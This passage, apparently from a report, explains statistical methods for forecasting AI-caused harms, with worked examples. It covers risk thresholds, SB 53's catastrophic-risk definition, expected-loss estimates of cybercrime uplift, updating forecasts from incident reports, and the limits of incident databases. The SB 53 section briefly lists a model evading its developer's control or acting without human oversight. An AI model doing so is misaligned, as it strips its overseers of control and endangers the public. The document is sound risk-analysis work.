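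Adding clusters to the gamma factor raises the chance of more than 100 harms only from 10% to 12%, and the 95th percentile from 118 to 125. If better evidence halved c, the variance in the worked example would fall from 1,200 to 525, whereas limiting every incident to one victim, with the same expected number of harms, would lower it only to 960.

### What each decision rule needs

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers mostly base their decisions on capability thresholds rather than on forecasts like these. A capability threshold triggers safety measures when a model can do certain things. It uses capability as a proxy for risk and does not specify how likely or severe the harm would be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a direct limit on likelihood and severity a risk threshold. They consider risk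 thresholds better in principle, but recommend using them mainly to help set capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable.

A limit on expected harm depends only on the mean, so it gives the same result for all five forecasts, whereas a cap on total harm depends on the upper tail. If a developer requires less than a 10% chance of more than 100 harms, the Poisson forecast, the clusters with known risks and the two-state safeguard pass, while both forecasts with the gamma factor narrowly fail. If the developer adds a second requirement of less than a 1% chance of more than 500 harms, only the two-state safeguard fails it.

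Whoever plans a compensation fund needs to know the size of the excess as well as its probability. For a fund that can cover 75 harms, the expected excess is about 28 under the two-state safeguard and 6.9 under the gamma factor.

Applying a rule against any harm requires the forecast probability of zero harms. None of the five forecasts comes close to passing, so such a rule makes sense only when the expected number of harms is far below 1. If the developer must be 95% sure of no harm in the year, the expected number can be at most 0.051 with single-victim incidents and known risks. If incidents have three victims on average, the limit rises to 0.154, because the rule restricts how often incidents happen but not how many people each one harms.

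Assessing a limit on the size of any one incident requires the incident rate and the size distribution. With 20 expected incidents and geometric sizes, the chance of an incident with more than 50 victims is about 1 in 32 million a year. Under the earlier power law, in which the probability of at least y victims is y^(−1.5), the chance is 5.3%, even though the expected total is lower, at 52 harms. Adding the shared gamma factor to the power law still gives 5.3%. The chance of exceeding this limit therefore depends heavily on the shape of the size distribution and hardly at all on the shared factor.

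Some regulators limit the risk to each person, regardless of the total harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. If the harm in the original three-group deployment were the user's own death, the low-risk group's risk would be broadly acceptable, the middle group's would fall between the two limits, and the high-risk group's would be 30 times the upper limit.

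### Single incidents under SB 53

California law has a threshold for single incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Property damage or loss of more than $1 billion also qualifies. In either case, the harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

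- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore excludes sixty deaths in sixty separate incidents, even if the developer is certain they will happen, but includes a single incident with 51 deaths if the model's conduct is on the list. A deployment with 50 expected single-victim incidents and a 1% chance of one with a thousand victims also has 60 expected harms, but it could pose a catastrophic risk. Whether it does depends partly on the word "material", which the definition does not tie to a probability.

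Much also depends on what counts as one incident, which the law's list of definitions does not explain. If 20 attacks use the same exploit and each injures three people, a court could treat them as 20 incidents with three victims each or as one with 60. An earlier draft would have made it easier to add them together. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft set the limit at more than 100 people and covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version halved the number of people but dropped "scheme" and "course of conduct".

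SB 53 also covers some smaller incidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and that category includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

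The definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks a large developer must address in the safety framework that the law requires it to publish. It does not cap harm. The developer chooses its own thresholds for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

### Attempts, success and harm per success

Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common measure for comparing companies' thresholds. Of the cyber thresholds they compare, only Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm. OpenAI's two thresholds describe what a model can do, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

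Their main example estimates how much cybercrime would increase if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a public interface. They divide cybercrime into ten routes of attack and calculate the expected loss for each by multiplying three inputs. Four of the routes show how much the inputs differ.

| Route | Extra attempts a year | Probability of success | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
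|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2 million |

Over all ten routes, the expected loss is $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of it comes from low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing.

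Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs are weak. They chose the values themselves to illustrate the method, and adjusted the figures for crime without AI so that the ten routes add up to an external estimate of $500 billion a year. They set the benefits of AI for cyber defence to zero. For ransomware against large firms, they use a 60% success rate because the model completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts. Multiplying their estimates for the separate stages of such an attack gives only 8.4%, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

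The formula's result can also change substantially depending on which attempts it includes. The 12% success rate for phishing applies only to the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million attempts from 10% to 12%, the expected loss from phishing would rise by another $16 billion.

The results are single figures with no probability distribution. The method that Anterola and colleagues build on calls for simulating the uncertainty in each input, but they leave that for later work. Every loss in the calculation scales with the $500 billion estimate, so all the losses share any error in it. That error could be large, since the estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A log-normal distribution with that interval has a c of about 0.8. With nearly two million extra successful phishing attacks expected, independent chance variation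 in their number would be negligible, but the error from the $500 billion estimate would remain.

The mean is also a poor guide to single large incidents. If every success on a route costs exactly the average, only the last two routes in the table can produce a loss above $1 billion, and together they do so about once in 380 years. But the model's forecast includes an average of 0.35 extra successful attacks a year on software suppliers and online services, with an average loss of $500 million. If one in ten of those cost more than $1 billion, the chance of such a loss in a given year would be about 1 in 27. Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly total with the $1 billion figure in SB 53, but they acknowledge that the law's figure applies to one incident and that most of their total comes from small crimes.

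They also estimate that restricting the model to vetted customers would reduce the expected loss to $0.32 billion, well below $1 billion, but this depends on how well the vetting works. A 1% chance that vetting failed for the whole year, leaving access as open as a public interface, would raise the expected loss to about $1 billion, and the developer would see no sign of the problem in 99 years out of 100.

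For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues find too little evidence to calculate expected harm. They outline a threshold that would be crossed if the estimated increase in an attacker's chance of success were large enough at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. This threshold depends on the upper tail of uncertainty, although they favour expected harm as the basic measure.

### The case for expected harm

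Expected harms add across deployments, so two deployments with 60 expected harms each have 120 between them, whether or not their errors are related. Tail probabilities can't be added this way because they depend on how the errors are related. With the gamma factor in both deployments, the chance of more than 200 harms in total is about 5% if their factors are independent and 10% if the deployments share one. A regulator overseeing several developers would need to know how their errors are correlated before it could enforce a cap on the total.

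Expected harm also allows comparisons between different kinds of risk. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds can use a common unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. This helps companies spend their safety budgets consistently. Limits on the tail can lead to odd choices. A common one, the FN-line, sets the highest acceptable frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people, for every value of N. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that such lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent results, and would instead minimise the average harm from accidents, measured as "expected disutility".

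A plant can fail a safety limit even though it has fewer expected deaths than a plant that passes. Suppose the limit for accidents with N or more deaths is 0.1/N a year. Plant A has only accidents with exactly 100 deaths, at a rate of 0.0011 a year, and fails because the limit for 100 or more deaths is 0.001. Plant B is exactly at the limit for every N up to 100 and has no larger accidents, so it passes. But plant A has 0.11 expected deaths a year and plant B has 0.52.

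The main objection to expected harm is that it treats losing 60 people for certain as equal to a 6% chance of losing a thousand. Thoma (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, objects similarly that judging medical treatments by their expected cost per year of healthy life imposes risk neutrality on patients who may not want it. Welfare economists have not settled the question for society as a whole, and *Assessing risky social situations* describes the sum of individual expected utilities as one of three competing approaches.

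Evans and Verlander's rule can partly meet this objection, because disutility doesn't have to be proportional to the number of people harmed. If it were the square of that number, the expected disutility would be 3,660 for the Poisson forecast, 4,560 with the gamma factor and 20,760 with the two-state safeguard. The developer would then need the variance as well as the mean, and someone would have to justify using the square.

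### The case for limits on the tail

A tail limit suits harms that become worse when many happen at once. A hospital can treat 60 patients over a year more easily than 600, and a fund that can pay 75 claims may fail at 500. Regulators of dangerous industries often treat large accidents separately for related reasons. *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major accident hazards, says judgements about safety spending should reflect the risk of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Koessler and colleagues find that regulators seem to limit deaths more often with several pairs of likelihood and severity than with a single expected value.

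But regulators disagree widely about where to set these limits. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Enforcement can also be weak. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says HSE's policy is not to enforce risk reduction when the case for it rests purely on societal risk, meaning the risk of many deaths at once.

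Tail probabilities are also harder to estimate. With a c of 0.5, the chance of more than 100 harms is about 10% whether the shared factor is gamma or log-normal. The chance of more than 500 is about 1 in 20 billion with the gamma and 1 in a million with the log-normal. A developer can't realistically tell from a few observed failures which distribution is right. Expected harm is partly subject to the same problem, since more than half of the 60 expected harms under the two-state safeguard come from the 5% chance that it fails. If that chance were really 10%, the mean would be 90.

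Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. With a tail limit, a company can do this without changing the expected count of 60. If it reports a c of 0.1 instead of 0.5 for the gamma factor, the chance of more than 100 harms falls from 10% to about 1 in 8,000. A regulator can guard against this by asking for the evidence behind c, because a value of 0.1 would need about a hundred observed failures to support it.

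## Checking the forecast against reported incidents

Once a system is in use, the harms that occur are evidence about the shared factor, which is often still very uncertain after pre-release testing. Because the same factor applies to everyone, harms involving some users help forecast the risk for the others.

### Updating the gamma factor after one quarter

In the three-group deployment with single-victim harms, the developer expects 60 harms a year, or 15 a quarter, and uses a gamma factor with shape 4. Suppose 27 harms occur in the first quarter and Θ keeps the same value all year. By Bayes' theorem, the new density for Θ is proportional to the old density times the probability of 27 harms:

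θ³ e^(−4θ) × (15θ)^27 e^(−15θ) ∝ θ^30 e^(−19θ)

This is another gamma distribution. Its shape is 4 + 27 = 31, and its mean is 31/(4 + 15) = 1.63. In general, if the original shape is a and the developer expected m harms and saw n, the new mean is (a + n)/(a + m). This is a weighted average of the original mean, 1, and the ratio of observed to expected harms, 27/15 = 1.8, with weights of 4 and 15.

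The forecast for the next three quarters rises from 45 harms to 45 × 1.63, or about 73. Its 95% range narrows from between 11 and 101 to between about 45 and 107.

A developer who treated the risks as known would still forecast 45 harms, because the reported incidents would not change their estimate of the rate. They would calculate the probability of a quarter with 27 or more harms as 1 in 300, whereas under the gamma factor it was about 1 in 10.

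The expected number of harms, m, has to reflect actual use. If every group had 80% more users than planned, the developer should have expected 27, and the multiplier would stay at 1.

Clustering also changes the calculation, because several harms from one incident are not independent evidence about the rate. Suppose the developer expected five incidents with an average of three victims each, but the 27 harms came from nine incidents. Counting incidents rather than harms gives a multiplier of (4 + 9)/(4 + 5) = 1.44 and a forecast of 65 harms.

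The update also assumes that the cause of the extra harms persists. If they came from a faulty model that the developer has since withdrawn, they provide little evidence about harms in the next three quarters.

Updating can't correct a distribution for Θ that excludes its true value. Under the two-state safeguard, Θ is either 0.5 or 10.5, so the expected count for a quarter is either 7.5 or 157.5. The 27 harms fit the lower value far better, and the update makes it practically certain that the safeguard is holding. The forecast for the rest of the year then falls from 45 to 22.5, even though the quarter was much worse than expected. But if the mean were 7.5, the probability of 27 or more harms would be about 1 in 34 million, so the developer should conclude that neither value of Θ is right.

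### When harms go unreported

Developers rarely hear about every harm. Suppose the number of harms is Poisson with mean μ, and each harm independently has a probability d of producing a report. The probability of r reported and s unreported harms is

[e^(−μ) μ^(r+s) / (r+s)!] × [(r+s)! / (r! s!)] d^r (1 − d)^s

The factor (r+s)! cancels, leaving the product of two Poisson probabilities, one for r with mean dμ and one for s with mean (1 − d)μ. The reported harms therefore also have a Poisson distribution.

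If the harms are overdispersed, the reports are less so. Let V be the variance-to-mean ratio of the harms. The reports have mean dE[N] and variance d²Var(N) + d(1 − d)E[N], so their ratio is

1 + d(V − 1)

With the gamma factor and 60 expected harms, V is 16. The ratio for reports is 8.5 if d is 0.5 but only 1.15 if d is 0.01. The number of reports can therefore look almost Poisson even when the number of harms varies much more than a Poisson count would.

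This formula assumes that each harm is reported independently of the others, but if the press covers an incident, it may well report all the victims. For the incidents with geometric sizes and a mean of three victims, the ratio for harms is 5. The ratio for reports is 3 if each harm has an independent 50% chance of being reported, but 5 if half of the incidents are reported in full and the rest are not reported. If large incidents are more likely to be reported, the ratio for reports can be higher than the ratio for harms.

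Under-reporting also changes the multiplier calculated from a given number of reports. If d is 0.5, the developer should expect 7.5 reports in the first quarter, so 27 reports give a multiplier of (4 + 27)/(4 + 7.5) = 2.7.

| Share of harms reported, d | Expected reports | Multiplier after 27 reports | Forecast harms, next three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1.63 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 121 |
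| 0.25 | 3.75 | 4.0 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 254 |

In the last row, the 27 reports are 18 times the expected number, but the multiplier is only 5.6 because the calculation still gives most of the weight to the original gamma distribution. Under that distribution, the probability of a multiplier above 5.6 was about 1 in 3 million, so either the distribution or the assumed d is probably wrong.

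In practice d is unknown, so it is another shared factor. The number of reports depends only on the product of d and Θ. If years of reports showed that this product was 1, Θ could still be 4 with a d of 0.25, or 1.33 with a d of 0.75. More reports of the same kind would improve the forecast of future reports but would not determine how many harms had occurred.

A second, independent list of harms can help estimate d, using a method epidemiologists call capture–recapture. Suppose the developer's own records contain 30 harms, a survey of hospitals finds 20, and 12 appear in both. The developer recorded 12 of the survey's 20 harms, so its d is about 0.6 and the total number of harms is about 30/0.6 = 50. The method fails if the same harms tend to reach both lists. Mengesha and colleagues think the two main public databases of AI incidents probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so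 comparing them would make d look too high.

Late reports make d lower for recent harms. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, fitted a log-normal distribution to the delays between autonomous-vehicle incidents and their reports. Its parameters imply a median delay of about 17 days and a very long tail. With those delays, only about 60% of the reports on a quarter's harms would arrive by the end of that quarter. A developer who ignored this would see an apparent fall in harm at the end of every period.

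### Why steady counts do not prove the forecast right

Suppose the true risks are 1.8 times the estimates all year. The developer expected 1.15 harms a week, but the actual average is 2.08. Every week has the same higher mean, so the weekly counts are still Poisson and their variance-to-mean ratio is about 1. A test for overdispersion therefore does not detect that the forecast is too low by almost half. The developer can detect this only by comparing the total with the forecast.

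Counts within the year are overdispersed only if the factor changes during the year. If Θ took a new, independent value each week, with c = 0.5, the ratio for weekly counts would be 1 + 1.15 × 0.25 = 1.29.

The usual test adds up the squared differences between the weekly counts and their average, then divides by the average. For Poisson counts over 52 weeks, the result has approximately a chi-squared distribution with 51 degrees of freedom. Dividing it by 51 gives an estimate of the variance-to-mean ratio, which for Poisson counts exceeds about 1.35 by chance one time in twenty. The test would therefore miss a true ratio of 1.29 more often than not. If the developer heard about only half of the harms, the ratio for reports would be 1.14, which is even harder to detect.

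Counting incidents over longer periods makes slow changes in Θ easier to see. If Θ changed each quarter instead of each week, the ratio for quarterly counts would be 1 + 15 × 0.25 = 4.75, but a year provides only four quarterly counts. If Θ changes every week, adding up the weeks doesn't help, because the ratio stays at 1.29.

Growth in use can also produce overdispersion. If the number of users doubles during the year, later weeks have higher counts even when nobody's risk changes. The developer should compare each week's count with the number expected from that week's users.

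Abraham and colleagues' data on autonomous vehicles show how much the unit of counting matters. The AI Incident Database contained 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, giving a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.2, and a negative binomial distribution fitted them hardly better than a Poisson. Elsewhere the paper gives ratios of 12 to 14, apparently because that analysis grouped the data by date of report. The 75 incidents generated 565 media reports, an average of 7.5 each. Even if incidents followed a Poisson distribution exactly, a count of media reports would be compound Poisson with a ratio of at least 7.5.

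The ratio of 1.2 doesn't show that the underlying events were nearly Poisson either. If the database recorded each event independently with probability 0.1, the ratio for all events would be 1 + 0.2/0.1 = 3.

### What incident databases count

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The latest batch described in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) added 148 entries between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. The rise from 233 to 362 is too large to be chance if incidents are independent. But it could come from more use of AI, more press attention or higher risk, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

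Some entries for those three months describe events that happened at other times, so the total doesn't measure how many incidents occurred in that period. Atherton, an editor of the database, also warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. About 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because coverage of an election there prompted a search of older local news. Eleven entries concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or related risks, but at most two of those events took place between May and July, according to the recorded dates.

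One database entry can also represent many people, such as the more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. The MIT AI Incident Tracker tries to capture each incident's scale and severity by using language models to classify the database's reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents and warns of sampling bias because reporting is voluntary. The tracker's *Number of People Affected* page sorts incidents by whether they involve more than a thousand or more than a million people. These categories are too coarse for fitting a size distribution, and they include people exposed to risk as well as people harmed.

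The severity ratings are also uncertain. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two human reviewers rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Totals also depend on how a database collects its entries. The OECD's monitor (OECD, 2025) had about 17,000 entries by September 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD figure includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor's software also groups news articles within a four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that later articles about the same event can therefore create extra entries.

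Most harms never reach either database. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes Atherton as calling all reporting worldwide "a fraction of the lived realities" of people who experience AI harms. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. If each filter let through 70% of what reached it, d would be about 0.12. The filters are also stricter for some harms than for others. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which examined 499 incidents, notes that databases built around single events tend to miss harms that accumulate slowly.

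### Crashes per mile and the missing exposure figures

Dividing the number of incidents by exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, gives a rate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls autonomous vehicles the one AI domain where a lack of exposure data is largely not a problem, because regulators can calculate crashes per million miles. California requires companies testing these vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles each year.

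Abraham and colleagues used these records to check the press-based database against something close to the true number of collisions. Between 2019 and early 2025, the database had at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised it no higher than 0.20. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but incidents in the database rose because press coverage surged.

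Abraham and colleagues also divided 39 database incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.3. The calculation is also flawed because the miles are all from California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere. The rate appeared to fall over time, but the trend was not statistically significant.

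For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate exposure from user numbers, web traffic and OpenAI's estimate of how many users discuss suicide. They estimate that conversations in the United States about suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, the number of people harmed in the cases they found in the OECD monitor rose from one to four. Someone with only that count would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The conclusion that they became safer per conversation is also tentative, because it held in only 59% of the runs when Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in their inputs.

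### What developers could publish

Mandatory reporting will not supply the missing information soon. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's SB 53 doesn't require public disclosure of incident reports, and under the EU's AI Act, reports go to different authorities, with no requirement that anyone combine or publish them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an open question. Developers already hold much of the missing information and could publish it without releasing any conversations.

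| Figure to publish | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Monthly users and sensitive conversations, by risk group | The expected count for actual use |
| Known harms, by date of occurrence and date of discovery | The multiplier and the reporting delay |
| Number of victims in each incident, and known common causes | The size distribution |
| How the developer looks for harms, and how many an audit found it had missed | The reporting probability, d |
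| Dates of changes to models and safeguards | Whether the shared factor stayed the same |

The unit of exposure has to suit the harm. For AI in hospitals, Santoro compares counting model outputs, clinical decisions the model informs, and patient visits in which the model is active. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same injuries would produce very different rates depending on the unit. A chatbot developer faces the same choice between messages, conversations and users, and could publish rates for all three.

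With exposure figures, anyone could check whether a rising count of harms meant a rising risk. Suppose a developer reports 27 harms among 101 million users in one quarter and 40 among 180 million in a later one. The rate falls from 0.27 to 0.22 per million users, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so these figures don't show a change in risk.

Even this comparison could mislead if it ignored the mix of users. In the three-group deployment, another 10,000 high-risk users would increase the number of users by only 0.01% but raise expected harms from 15 to 22.5 a quarter. Harms per user would rise by half although no individual's risk had changed. Separate figures for each risk group would show that the increase came from the added high-risk users.
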